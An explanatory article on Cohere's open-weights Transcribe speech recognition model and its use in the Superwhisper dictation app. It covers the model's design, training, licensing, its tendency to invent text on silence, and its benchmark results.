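# Cohere's open-source transcription model in Superwhisper

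## Speech recognition, dictation apps and the two companies

On 28 July 2026 Superwhisper, a Toronto dictation app, added a speech recognition model called Transcribe to the models its users can choose from. Transcribe was made by Cohere, a much larger AI company in the same city. In Superwhisper's announcement, *Superwhisper partners with Cohere to bring Transcribe to local dictation*, James (2026) calls the result "a fully Canadian, sovereign stack" that works with no internet connection.

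Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns live or recorded speech into text. It produces video captions and meeting transcripts, and most phones use it for the microphone button on the keyboard. A dictation app runs an ASR model when the user presses a keyboard shortcut, letting them speak in any program where they would otherwise type. People use these apps for emails and messages. According to BetaKit's *Superwhisper partners with Cohere for all-Canadian voice-to-text AI*, software developers in particular have taken to dictation because it lets them speak instructions to AI coding agents instead of typing them.

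### From the key press to the text

On a Mac, a Superwhisper user clicks into a text field, presses Option and Space, and talks. The app records until the user stops, then sends the recording to a voice model, which is the ASR model, to be turned into plain text. Other apps work in much the same way, with small additions. For example, the one in Voice Mode's *Dictation* cuts the silence from both ends of the recording before transcribing it.

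The user can keep the transcript as it is or have a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) rewrite it as an email, a note or a cleaner transcript. In an interview, Deepgram's *AIMinds #014*, Superwhisper's founder Neil Chudleigh gave the example of a speaker who names the wrong time for a meeting and corrects it mid-sentence. The language model can keep the right time and remove the mistake. The app can also replace a spoken keyword with stored text, such as a link to the user's calendar, a step that needs no AI. Finally, it pastes the result into whatever window the user has open or, with a different setting, simulates the key presses.

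The text normally appears all at once after the speaker finishes, so the delay a user notices is the pause between the last spoken word and the pasted text. Some voice models can show words as they are spoken, but Chudleigh prefers to leave this off when writing, believing that watching the transcript distracts people from what they are trying to say.

### Local and cloud transcription

A cloud model runs on a company's servers, so the app sends the recording over the internet and gets text back. A local model runs on the user's own computer or phone. Superwhisper began with only local models and now offers both. Chudleigh argued for local models on the grounds that people who handle health, legal or government information should be able to dictate it without sending it anywhere, just as they can when they type it.

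The plainest difference between local and cloud voice models is privacy. With a local model, the audio stays on the device. With a cloud model, according to Superwhisper's *Under the hood*, the audio passes through the company's relay server to the model's provider, which sees a request from Superwhisper and not the user's account. Superwhisper promises that nobody keeps the recording for training. That may well be true, but users have to take it on trust. The voice model and the language model that processes its transcript have separate settings. Superwhisper says users commonly pair a local voice model with a cloud language model, which keeps the audio on the device but sends the transcribed text to the cloud.

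Delay is less predictable. Chudleigh recommended cloud models for older or weaker machines, and that advice still holds, but on a recent Apple chip a local model can be much faster. Superwhisper measured a delay of 0.07 seconds on an Apple M4 for Parakeet V3, a small local model from the chipmaker Nvidia. Superwhisper's *OpenAI GPT Transcribe* reports 0.79 seconds for a cloud service in the same test. The two models also differ, so the network does not explain the whole gap.

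Running a model locally takes up disk space and memory. The downloads in Superwhisper's *Choose a model and create your first mode* range from 75 megabytes to 3 gigabytes. Users can have the app unload a model from memory sooner, but they then have to wait for it to load again at the next dictation. On Windows, the larger models need a graphics processor that supports Vulkan, a standard programming interface. Without one, they run on the main processor, which is much slower.

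A cloud provider has to pay for servers to process every recording, while a local model runs on a machine the customer already owns. But the local models Transcribe and Parakeet still require Superwhisper's paid Pro plan, as do all the cloud models. The free models are versions of Whisper, an older model from OpenAI. Superwhisper's pages are inconsistent about which versions are free. The setup guide lists all of them, while *Under the hood* lists only the three smallest.

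### How to measure a transcript

The standard measure of accuracy is word error rate (WER). A tester compares the model's output with a correct transcript, the reference, and counts three kinds of mistake, which Picovoice, a maker of speech software, defines as follows. A substitution puts one word in place of another, a deletion leaves a word out, and an insertion adds a word that nobody spoke. Then

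$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

If someone dictates "please send the draft to Priya before noon on Friday" and the app returns "please send draft to prior before noon on Friday", the transcript has one substitution ("prior" for "Priya") and one deletion (the missing "the"). The reference has ten words, so the WER is 2/10, or 20%. Lower is better. Insertions also count as errors, so a model that adds enough words that weren't spoken can score above 100%.

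The two mistakes in that sentence count equally, although hardly anyone would notice the missing "the", while the lost name leaves the message without its recipient. For this reason, Superwhisper's *Speech to text benchmarks* scores names and specialist terms separately. In the September 2026 results, the dictation app Wispr Flow had a lower WER than Deepgram's cloud model Nova 3 (8.7% against 10.1%), but also a lower recall, the share of expected terms that a model gets right (62.5% against 83.3%). Superwhisper competes with Wispr Flow, so the comparison is not neutral. It did switch off Wispr Flow's clean-up step first, because rewritten text cannot fairly be scored word for word.

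WER leaves out other things that matter in dictation. The best-known public ranking is the Open ASR Leaderboard, hosted by Hugging Face, a company whose site distributes AI models. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open ASR Leaderboard* that they remove punctuation, capital letters and filler words such as "um" from both texts before comparing them, and write numbers the same way in each. This keeps a model from losing points because a dataset's transcribers had different habits. It also means a model gets no credit for a well-placed comma, which someone dictating an email would otherwise have to add by hand.

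A WER also depends on the recordings used to measure it. Parakeet V3 averages 6.32% on the leaderboard's short English clips and 10.7% in Superwhisper's own test. Both averages cover eight datasets, but the tests share only some of them, and Superwhisper tests the version that ships in its app. Results from the two tests therefore cannot be compared with each other.

The usual measure of transcription speed is RTFx, the length of the audio divided by the time taken to transcribe it, so a higher number is faster. If a minute of speech takes three seconds, RTFx is 20. The number depends heavily on the machine. Parakeet V3 reaches 118 on an Apple M4 and 3,330 on the leaderboard, where Srivastav and colleagues ran the models on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, with up to 64 clips at once. Past a certain point, extra speed makes little difference to the user. A ten-second dictation takes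 about three quarters of a second at an RTFx of 13 and less than a tenth of a second at 118, and few people would mind either wait.

### Parameters and open weights

Parameters are the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training and then used to compute its output. Parakeet V3 has about 0.6 billion parameters and Transcribe about 2 billion. They must be in memory while the model runs, so their number largely determines whether a model suits a phone, a laptop or only a server.

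A model's parameters are also called weights, and a model has open weights if its developer publishes them for anyone to download. The developer may still keep the training data and training code private. Cohere (2026) calls Transcribe an "open source release", a looser phrase that companies often use for the same thing. The model's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, so another company can put Transcribe in a paid app. Superwhisper could not do this with GPT Transcribe, the OpenAI model in the delay test above, because OpenAI offers it as a cloud service.

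### Whisper and Parakeet

OpenAI published the weights of Whisper in 2022, and much of today's local dictation grew from that release. Whisper handles 99 languages. It processes at most 30 seconds of audio at a time, so software has to cut longer recordings into pieces. By March 2026 newer models had overtaken it on accuracy, but about a third of the open models on the leaderboard still derived from it. Superwhisper offers Whisper in several sizes. The smallest versions download quickly but are less accurate, and the 75-megabyte one gets 20.3% of words wrong in the company's test.

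Parakeet is Nvidia's family of small, fast models. Both designs have an encoder, which analyses the sound, and a decoder, which produces the text, and most of the difference in speed comes from the decoder. Whisper's is a transformer, the type of network that language models use, and it runs through a large computation for each fragment of a word. Parakeet's is a much lighter component called a token-and-duration transducer. Along with each fragment it predicts how much of the audio that fragment covers, and then skips ahead by that amount. Srivastav and colleagues found that this type of decoder generally costs some accuracy against the best transformer-based systems. Against Whisper it costs none on English, as their results and Superwhisper's both show:

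| | Whisper Large v3 Turbo | Parakeet V2 | Parakeet V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages (leaderboard) | 99 | 1 (English) | 25 |
| WER, leaderboard, short English clips | 7.83% | 6.05% | 6.32% |
| RTFx, leaderboard, Nvidia A100 | 200 | 3,390 | 3,330 |
| WER, Superwhisper's test, Apple M4 | 10.9% | 10.4% | 10.7% |
| RTFx, Superwhisper's test, Apple M4 | 9.4 | 133 | 118 |
| Download in Superwhisper | 1.6 GB | 476 MB | 494 MB |

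Parakeet V3 is more than twelve times as fast as this version of Whisper on the laptop chip, with about the same accuracy and less than a third of the size. These advantages probably explain why Parakeet was Superwhisper's default local model before the partnership. Superwhisper warns that the Parakeet models can punctuate poorly and occasionally output made-up text when the recording contains only one word. They also don't cover most of Whisper's languages. V3 lacks Chinese, Arabic and Korean, for example.

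### Superwhisper and Cohere

Neil Chudleigh founded Superwhisper in 2023, after nearly ten years at PartnerStack, a company he co-founded that runs affiliate sales programmes for software firms. He wrote the app for himself as a side project because he found Apple's own dictation "very, very bad". Product Hunt's *superwhisper* dates the Mac launch to 24 July 2023 and the iPhone version to April 2024; a Windows version has followed. Chudleigh wanted to give users control over the tool, and they still pick a voice model and a language model for each kind of writing. Some of those models are Superwhisper's own, including the cloud model S1-Voice, which has the lowest WER in the company's benchmark. Superwhisper is therefore testing its own models against competitors', although it also publishes the results in which others do better. At first, 80 to 90% of revenue came from individual users.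 The company told BetaKit that business plans brought in 40% by July 2026.

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in 2019. Gomez and Frosst came from Google Brain, Google's AI research division, and Gomez co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, according to Quartz's *What is Cohere*. The company sells language models to businesses and governments, which use them for document search, customer support and summaries. It had 300 customers by October 2026, including Bell Canada and the banks RBC and TD, according to Dina (2026) in *‘Frontier fatalism’*. That month it completed the first part of a funding round that, by its own figures, would value it at C$35.7 billion. The investors include the Canadian government and Nvidia, which makes Parakeet. In September Cohere had also agreed to merge with the German AI company Aleph Alpha, though the deal still needed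 regulators' approval, according to Potter (2026) in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*. Speech recognition is a small part of Cohere's work. In March 2026, Srivastav and colleagues counted 18 Nvidia models and one Cohere model on their leaderboard.

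## March 2026: Cohere releases Transcribe

Cohere released Transcribe, its first audio model, on 26 March 2026. It entered the Open ASR Leaderboard at number one for English. Anyone could download the 2-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. Cohere also ran it on its own servers, where customers could try it for free within rate limits, with files of up to 25 megabytes. Companies that needed more could rent a dedicated server by the hour.

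Transcribe handles 14 languages. Nine are European (English, French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Dutch, Polish and Greek), and the other five are Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. Cohere (2026) specifies in a technical post on Hugging Face that "Chinese" means Mandarin. Parakeet V3 covers none of the five non-European languages.

Cohere built the model for large organisations. In BetaKit's *Q&A*, product manager Cassie Cao said that companies process huge amounts of recorded speech and want transcription that copes with several speakers and varied accents. In its announcement, Cohere (2026) listed meetings, speech analytics and customer support as uses, but not personal dictation. It also said it was working to connect the model to North, its platform for AI agents. Some businesses also wanted to keep their recordings on their own machines. According to VentureBeat,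 they had to choose between closed services, which send the audio elsewhere, and open models, which were less accurate. Cohere kept Transcribe small enough to run on a customer's own hardware, which later made it usable on a laptop.

### From sound to spectrogram

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements. Before Transcribe receives a clip, the software around it converts the recording to 16,000 measurements per second (16 kHz) and averages stereo channels into one. A ten-second dictation therefore becomes 160,000 numbers.

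Speech is hard to recognise directly from these numbers because vowels differ in their mix of frequencies. So the software takes 400 measurements, or 25 milliseconds of sound, and calculates how strong each frequency is. It then does the same for a window starting 10 milliseconds later. Hugging Face's *CohereAsr*, which documents the software Cohere recommends for running the model, gives these settings.

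Next, the software groups the frequencies into 128 bands. The bands are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, following the mel scale, which approximates how people hear differences in pitch. Finally, it takes the logarithm of each band's strength, so that a quiet consonant still registers next to a loud vowel. The result, a log-Mel spectrogram, is like a picture of the sound, with time along one side, pitch along the other, and brighter points where the sound is stronger. For the ten-second dictation, it is about 1,000 columns wide and 128 rows high.

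The standard software gives the model at most 35 seconds of audio at a time. It cuts longer recordings at the quietest tenth of a second near the end of each stretch, which makes it less likely to split a word. The model transcribes the pieces separately, and the software joins the text.

### The encoder

Transcribe's encoder is a Conformer, a design that Gulati, Qin and colleagues introduced at Google in *Conformer* (2020). It combines attention with convolution. Attention, the main component of a transformer, lets the model compare each moment of the clip with every other moment, so a clear word late in a sentence can help identify a slurred one near the start. Convolution slides a small filter along the clip and processes only neighbouring moments together, which suits short patterns such as the burst of a "t".

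An encoder stacks many identical blocks, and each block applies both operations in turn. If $x$ is the block's input, its output $y$ is

$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde{x} &= x + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{FFN}(x)\\
x' &= \tilde{x} + \text{Attention}(\tilde{x})\\
x'' &= x' + \text{Conv}(x')\\
y &= \text{LayerNorm}\left(x'' + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{FFN}(x'')\right)
\end{aligned}$$

FFN is a feed-forward network, which processes each moment separately. LayerNorm rescales the numbers to keep them in a steady range. Each of the first three lines adds a correction to what came before, so a block refines its input without rebuilding it.

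Gulati and colleagues tested the design by turning a Conformer back into an ordinary transformer one step at a time. On the harder of two test sets made from audiobooks, WER rose from 4.3% to 5.6%. Removing the convolution accounted for 0.4 points of the increase.

Cohere used Fast Conformer, a later version from Nvidia. *Fast Conformer with Linearly Scalable Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition* (Rekesh, Koluguri et al., 2023) reduced the encoder's computation by shortening the sequence before the blocks begin. The original Conformer merges every four columns of the spectrogram into one, while Fast Conformer merges every eight, so each remaining frame covers 80 milliseconds. Attention compares every frame with every other, so halving the frames quarters the comparisons. With some smaller changes, the encoder ran 2.8 times as fast, and its WER was slightly lower (4.99% against 5.19%).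 Nvidia also uses Fast Conformer in Parakeet.

Transcribe reduces the 1,000 columns of the ten-second dictation to 125 frames. These then pass through 48 blocks, according to KevinLi11's *Cohere Transcribe 03-2026 (LLM-ASR)*, a version of the model adapted for Huawei chips. The blocks still output 125 frames, but the numbers in each now describe the speech in its context.

### The decoder

The decoder, a transformer with eight layers, turns these frames into text. It outputs tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of 16,384. Before it starts, the software gives it a short prompt that sets the language and turns punctuation on or off.

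The decoder then calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary from the encoder's frames and the text so far. The software normally adds the most probable token to the text and runs the decoder again, until the decoder produces a special token that marks the end. Because each choice depends on the earlier words, the decoder can tell apart words that sound the same, such as "their" and "there".

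### Why most of the parameters are in the encoder

The encoder runs once per clip and can process all the frames in parallel. The decoder runs once per token and can't start a token until it has finished the previous one. Ten seconds of speech might contain 25 words, or perhaps 35 tokens, which would take one encoder pass and 35 decoder passes.

The decoder can take much longer than the encoder. In a test in *Aligner-Encoders* (2025), a small encoder processed a batch of 11.5-second clips in 32 milliseconds. A transformer decoder took 8.5 milliseconds per token, partly because it was also searching through alternative transcripts. At that rate, 100 tokens would take 850 milliseconds, more than 25 times as long as the encoder took.

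So a designer who wants a large but fast model should make the encoder large and the decoder small. Cohere put more than 90% of Transcribe's parameters in the encoder. The published dimensions support this figure. Each decoder layer has about 17 million parameters, so the eight layers have about 134 million. The tables that convert tokens to numbers and back add at most 34 million. Together, the layers and tables have at most about 170 million parameters, less than a tenth of the total.

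Cohere's post cites *Training and Inference Efficiency of Encoder-Decoder Speech Models* (2025) as a precedent. In it, Żelasko, Dhawan and colleagues took Canary-1B, an Nvidia model with 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers, and cut the decoder to four. RTFx rose from 345 to 1,097, but the model became less accurate, especially at translation. Adding eight layers to the encoder restored the accuracy and reduced RTFx only slightly, to 992. The new model's WER on the leaderboard's English tests was 6.5%, compared with 6.54% for the original. So the large decoder had added a lot of delay and little accuracy, at least in that model.

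Several of Transcribe's rivals instead use a full language model as the decoder. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes one of these, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, in which an encoder with 300 million parameters feeds a language model with 1.7 billion. The language model brings knowledge of names and the world from its earlier training, and developers can give it background text to help with unusual terms. Cohere argues that such models are cheaper to train but slower and more expensive to run, because the language model has to run for every token. Timings in *X-AuT* (2026) support this. In a speech model of the same general type, the encoder took 88 of 1,672 milliseconds on an Nvidia data-centre chip, and generating the text took most of the rest.

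*Efficient Sequence Transduction by Jointly Predicting Tokens and Durations* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced the decoder that lets Parakeet skip through the audio. At each step, a small network takes a single encoder frame and the most recent text as input. If the frame is silent, the network can output a blank and jump over part of the silence. An ordinary transducer has to move through the audio frame by frame. The paper's version was up to 2.82 times as fast, with similar accuracy.

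Parakeet also works through the clip in order, but each step takes very little computation. Transcribe's decoder runs eight layers of attention, over both the text and the whole clip, for each token. This is one reason Transcribe, with an RTFx of about 525 on the leaderboard, is much slower than Parakeet V3, at 3,330. Another is that Transcribe has more than three times as many parameters. A large encoder also slows transcription more on a laptop than on a data-centre chip, which can do far more of the work in parallel.

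### Training

Cohere trained Transcribe from scratch, which means that the parameters started as random numbers and not as a copy of an existing model. The training was supervised, so every recording came with a transcript. The model learned to predict each token of the transcript from the audio $x$ and the correct tokens before it. Its score on a clip was the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

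where $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the transcript. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 90%, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At 10% it adds 2.3. Training adjusts the parameters, a little at a time, to bring the total down.

Cohere trained the model on 0.5 million hours of "curated audio transcript pairs", according to its technical post. That is about six times the 85,000 hours behind Canary-1B. The Qwen team used far more for its encoder, about 40 million hours, but those transcripts were pseudo-labels, which are produced by software. Cohere does not explain who or what wrote its transcripts. The company added synthetic data after studying the model's errors, and it used an internal process to filter out bad examples.

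Cohere also mixed background noise into the recordings, at signal-to-noise ratios between 0 and 30 decibels. At 0 decibels the noise is as strong as the speech, and at 30 the speech has a thousand times the power of the noise. The transcripts stayed the same, so the model had to learn to ignore the noise. That should help people who dictate in a café or next to a fan. According to BetaKit, Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst said the model could capture speech over the whir of a blender.

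The decoder's prompt includes a punctuation setting because some public datasets, including the audiobook collection Multilingual LibriSpeech, have transcripts without punctuation or capitals. If Cohere had mixed these in without the setting, the model might have learned to leave out punctuation at random. The setting let it learn from both kinds of transcript. Punctuation is on by default, which most people want when they dictate an email.

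### Open source or open weights

Cohere's announcement calls Transcribe "open-source" in the headline and "open-weights" in a caption further down. VentureBeat called it "open-weight", as did *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026), an outside study that tested the model. In a discussion of the release on the forum Hacker News, one reader asked where the source code was if the model was open source.

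Cohere published the parameters, the tokeniser and a general description of the design and training. The code for running the model is also public. Cohere also improved vLLM, an open-source program for running models on servers, to handle clips of different lengths more efficiently. But the company has not released the training code, the data or a list of datasets, and it calls its method for balancing the data proprietary. When BetaKit asked about the training data, Cao replied that she "probably cannot comment too much".

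The best-known standard for the term comes from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the definition of open-source software. The standard requires developers of an AI system to release the parameters, the complete training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't have to share the data itself if they can't, but they must describe all of it, including where it came from and how they selected and labelled it. The same conditions apply to anything described as "open source weights". Transcribe meets the requirement for parameters but not the requirements for training code and data information.

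Cohere still has a case for calling the model open source. Apache 2.0 is an open-source software licence that lets people use, change, share and sell the model without asking the company. As another reader on Hacker News pointed out, several of Cohere's other models are free only for non-commercial use. The Open Source Initiative's definition also has no legal force.

The missing pieces make little difference to an app developer. The iPhone app Whisper Memos added Transcribe within days of the release, and by then developers could already adapt the model to other hardware and software. They can also change the model without the original data. In July, Cohere released a version further trained on Arabic speech, which covers all the major dialects, and anyone with suitable recordings could do something similar. One small obstacle is that users have to request permission to download the model,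 according to Dell's Hugging Face page for it. Once they have a copy, the licence lets them pass it on.

The gaps matter more to anyone who wants to check the model, because outsiders cannot find out whose voices Cohere used or whether those people agreed to it. They also cannot confirm that the training data excluded recordings from the public tests. Cohere says it checked for such overlap but has not published the results. "Open weights" is therefore a more accurate term than "open source".

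### What the limits mean for dictation

Transcribe does not detect which language someone is speaking, so the user or the app has to set it in advance. The tokeniser contains tags for about 180 languages, but only 14 of them work, according to the code of *parakeet-rs 0.3.5*, a third-party program that can run the model. Someone who always dictates in English can set the language once, but someone who writes to colleagues in French and clients in English has to switch every time, which is easy to forget. Qwen3-ASR avoids this problem by detecting the language and outputting its name before the transcript.

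Mixing languages within a dictation is also unreliable. Cohere trained the model on single-language recordings. It has seen Transcribe handle English mixed with another language, but describes the results as inconsistent. Many bilingual people mix languages without thinking. A French speaker at a software company might ask a colleague to "envoyer le draft avant le meeting", and Transcribe might get "draft" or "meeting" wrong.

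The model does not record when each word was spoken (timestamps) or who spoke it (diarization). Neither matters much for ordinary dictation, where one person speaks and the app pastes plain text, but both are important for subtitles and meetings. Developers can add them with other models. For example, the Qwen team released a model that works out the timing of each word in a finished transcript, in 11 languages.

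A Hacker News reader noted a limit that Cohere does not list: Transcribe does not seem to accept a custom vocabulary or a prompt with background information. An app therefore cannot give the model a colleague's name, such as Priya, in advance. It has to correct the name afterwards, for instance with a language model.

The most troublesome limit for dictation is that Transcribe can invent words when nobody is speaking. Cohere warns that the model is "eager to transcribe, even non-speech sounds", including faint background noise. This is partly because the decoder is good at continuing text and returns an empty transcript only if its first token is the end token. Cohere added noise to speech in training, which teaches a model to find the words behind the noise but not to recognize when there are none. The Qwen team did include recordings without speech in its training, and its model has a specific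 output for them.

Cohere has not said how often Transcribe invents words. The problem is best documented in Whisper, which also has a transformer decoder. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Barański and colleagues found Whisper Large v3 produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. The text was often a repeated acknowledgement, a filler word or a phrase that sounded like a subtitle. This rate can't be applied to Transcribe, which has different training data and a much smaller decoder, but it shows how common the problem can be.

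In a dictation app, such a phrase goes straight into whatever the user is writing. People often pause to think after pressing the shortcut, or leave the recording running after they finish. A stray "thank you" at the end of an email is harmless, but an invented phrase might do harm in a medical note or an instruction to a coding agent.

Cohere recommends putting a noise gate or a voice-activity detector in front of the model. A noise gate mutes everything below a certain volume, so it removes the hum of a computer but lets through a slammed door. A voice-activity detector is a small model that estimates how likely each short stretch of audio is to contain speech. The app keeps the stretches above a chosen threshold, usually with a little audio on either side, and discards the rest. If nothing passes, the app can skip Transcribe and paste nothing.

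If the threshold is too high, the detector cuts off quiet speakers and the soft beginnings of words, and if it is too low, noise gets through. A detector also can't filter out talking on a television in the background, because that is real speech.

The app provides this protection, not the model. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that detectors and similar filters help with Whisper but are lost when someone runs the model in software without them. It proposes retraining the model instead. Training on clips without speech was not enough, because one model that learned to output nothing for them also deleted 58% of repeated speech. A better mix added clips of a synthetic voice saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. It cut invented text on silent clips from 61.9% to 2.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary speech. Since Transcribe's weights are open, other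 developers could try the same retraining. Until someone does, each app that uses the model has to supply its own detector.

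## March to July 2026: How accurate the model was shown to be

On 26 March 2026, Transcribe took first place for English on Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard, with an average word error rate of 5.42%. The leaderboard had launched in September 2023 and ranked 86 models by 27 March 2026. Most of what people said about Transcribe's accuracy over the next four months was based on the 5.42% figure.

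A developer enters a model by submitting its scores and a script that runs it on the test sets. Hugging Face reruns the script on its own hardware before publishing anything, so the 5.42%, an average across eight English test sets, does not rest on Cohere's testing alone. Srivastav and colleagues describe the recordings, and the scores below come from Cohere's model card.

| Test set | Recordings | Hours | Transcribe | Zoom Scribe v1 | Whisper Large v3 |
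|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | Meetings | 9 | 8.15% | 10.03% | 15.95% |
| Earnings-22 | Company earnings calls | 5 | 10.84% | 9.53% | 11.29% |
| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube | 40 | 9.33% | 9.61% | 10.02% |
| LibriSpeech clean | Audiobooks | 5.4 | 1.25% | 1.63% | 2.01% |
| LibriSpeech other | Noisier audiobooks | 5.1 | 2.37% | 2.81% | 3.91% |
| SPGISpeech | Financial meetings | 100 | 3.08% | 1.59% | 2.94% |
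| TED-LIUM | TED talks | 3 | 2.49% | 3.22% | 3.86% |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament speeches | 5 | 5.87% | 5.37% | 9.54% |
| Average | | | 5.42% | 5.47% | 7.44% |

The average gives every set the same weight, so three hours of TED talks count for as much as 100 hours of financial meetings. None of the sets contains dictation. The talks and parliamentary speeches come closest, with one person speaking into a microphone, but those speakers have usually prepared what they want to say, while someone dictating an email makes up the sentences on the spot.

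The leaderboard's software removes punctuation and capitals and converts spellings to American ones, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). A model's score therefore does not drop if it writes "color" when a Canadian user wants "colour".

Parakeet V3, Superwhisper's default local model, had an average WER of 6.32%, or about 63 mistakes per 1,000 words, compared with 54 for Transcribe. Parakeet was more than six times as fast, but Transcribe was the fastest open model with a WER below 6%, and its RTFx was 525. Nvidia's Canary Qwen 2.5B was next at 418, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B reached 148.

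### The lead over Zoom

Zoom Scribe v1, a closed model from the video-call company, came second at 5.47%. The gap of 0.05 percentage points is about one extra mistake in every 2,000 words.

Transcribe did better than Zoom on five of the eight sets. Its largest advantage, 1.88 points, was on the AMI meetings. Without that set, Zoom has the lower average error rate, 4.82% against Transcribe's 5.03%. ElevenLabs Scribe v2 and Canary Qwen also move ahead of Transcribe, which drops to fourth of the nine models in Cohere's table.

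The AMI result may still reflect a real strength. Cohere intended the model to be used for meetings, among other things, and meetings are hard to transcribe. Whisper gets its worst score on AMI. But a meeting where several people talk freely is quite different from one person dictating into a laptop.

Narrow leads like this are common. Oh (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, objects to how developers describe them. Cohere called Transcribe "state-of-the-art". Oh argues that readers take this phrase to mean that the model has the best average, that the improvement is large enough to matter, that the model wins on most of the tests, and that a small change to the tests would not change the ranking.

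Oh checks each assumption with a simple statistic. For the effect size, let $\delta$ be Zoom's WER minus Transcribe's on one test set. The effect size divides the average of these differences by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary from set to set:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}(\delta)}{\text{standard deviation}(\delta)} = \frac{0.051}{1.11} \approx 0.05$$

The win rate is the share of sets on which the leading model does better. The breakdown point is the smallest share of the sets that someone would have to remove to reverse the ranking. Oh calls a lead fragile if any of the three fails to exceed its threshold. Applied to the scores on Cohere's model card, the tests give these results:

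| Test | Threshold | Transcribe's lead over Zoom Scribe v1 | Transcribe's lead over Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| Win rate | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Breakdown point | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The lead over Zoom fails two of the three tests and barely passes the other. Removing any one of AMI, TED-LIUM or the noisier LibriSpeech set reverses the ranking, even though the two models are less than half a point apart on that LibriSpeech set.

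Oh ran the same tests on the leaderboard as of 30 October 2025, five months before Transcribe joined it. The top 20 models form 190 pairs, and in 45.79% of them the higher-ranked model failed at least one test. The top two models were then 0.11 points apart, about twice the gap between Transcribe and Zoom. Oh partly blames the small number of test sets, since with only eight, any one can decide a close ranking. But the rates for the paper's nine other leaderboards, some with many more test sets, ranged from 39% to 75%.

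One reply is that people choosing a model only need to know which does best on average. Oh agrees that averages help people find good models, and disputes only that an average can show one model to be superior. The average was a good guide for Superwhisper's choice. The company could not have put Zoom's closed model on its users' laptops, so Transcribe's 0.05-point lead over that model hardly mattered. Whisper was a real alternative, and Transcribe's lead over Whisper Large v3 passes all three tests easily. Whisper comes out ahead only if SPGISpeech is the only dataset left.

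### Other languages, long recordings and human judges

Closed models did better than Transcribe on tests beyond short English clips. In the leaderboard's multilingual ranking, which averages results in German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, Transcribe came fourth with an error rate of 3.83%. It was behind ElevenLabs Scribe v2 (2.67%), AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro (3.23%) and Mistral's open model Voxtral Small 24B (3.70%). Parakeet V3 and Whisper Large v3 both had 4.81%. Voxtral has about twelve times as many parameters as Transcribe and ran at less than a tenth of the speed, so it would be a poor fit for most laptops.

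The results differ a lot by language. Transcribe had a word error rate of 2.81% in Spanish but 5.60% in Portuguese, where Whisper did better. In French, its rate was 4.05%, compared with 5.42% for Parakeet V3. The leaderboard has no separate score for Canadian French. All the recordings in this ranking are of people reading aloud, which probably explains why the error rates are lower than the English average, even though these languages are usually harder for the models than English.

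The leaderboard does not cover eight of Transcribe's 14 languages. Cohere tested the model in those languages itself, using public datasets, and reported that it matched or beat the best open model in each. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, Cohere counted wrong characters instead of wrong words. Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so counting wrong words would first require splitting the text into words.

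On English recordings longer than 30 seconds, including complete earnings calls and long interviews, Transcribe's WER was 9.73%. This was the best result for an open model, ahead of Parakeet V3 at 10.7%, but four closed services did better, led by ElevenLabs at 7.32%. Srivastav and colleagues were not certain why the closed services had such a clear lead, but they suggest that the companies may have tuned their models for this kind of material. Results can also depend on how software splits a long recording and on the repetitions and false starts in unrehearsed speech. Someone transcribing an hour-long call would notice the difference in accuracy, though few people dictate for long enough to do so.

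Cohere also had trained annotators compare Transcribe's output with that of other models, two transcripts at a time. It told them to consider first whether a transcript preserved the meaning, and also to prefer transcripts that avoided invented text, got names right, and kept to the speaker's words with suitable formatting. These criteria are closer than WER to what a dictation user cares about.

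The annotators preferred Transcribe in 61% of comparisons on average, according to a MarkTechPost review of speech models that gmagazine republished in July. They preferred it in 64% of comparisons with Whisper Large v3 and 78% with IBM's Granite 4.0 1B Speech.

Cohere said that the human judgments were consistent with the benchmark scores, but the results for Granite and Whisper suggest otherwise. Annotators rejected Granite more often than Whisper, even though Granite's WER is only 0.1 points worse than Transcribe's and Whisper's is 2 points worse. Formatting may be the reason, because the leaderboard ignores punctuation and capitals but people reading a transcript do not. The test supports the claim that Transcribe's output reads well, but not that a small difference in WER predicts what people will prefer. Cohere ran the test itself and described the recordings only as "real-world audio",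 so nobody else can repeat it.

### Hidden test sets

Anyone can download the leaderboard's eight test sets and their transcripts. A developer could train on them, on purpose or by accident. It could also collect training data that closely resembles one of the sets, which raises the score without making the model much better at anything else. Hugging Face calls this "benchmaxxing".

On 6 May 2026 Hugging Face added about 30 hours of private recordings from Appen and DataoceanAI, two companies that supply speech data. Some speakers read from a script and others talk freely, in American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian accents. Developers submit their models as before, and Hugging Face runs them on the private recordings. It publishes averages for scripted speech, conversation, American accents and other accents, but not the score on each set, because developers could then work out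 which supplier's data would help them most. There is therefore no separate score for the hour and a half of Canadians reading aloud, which would be an interesting test for an all-Canadian product.

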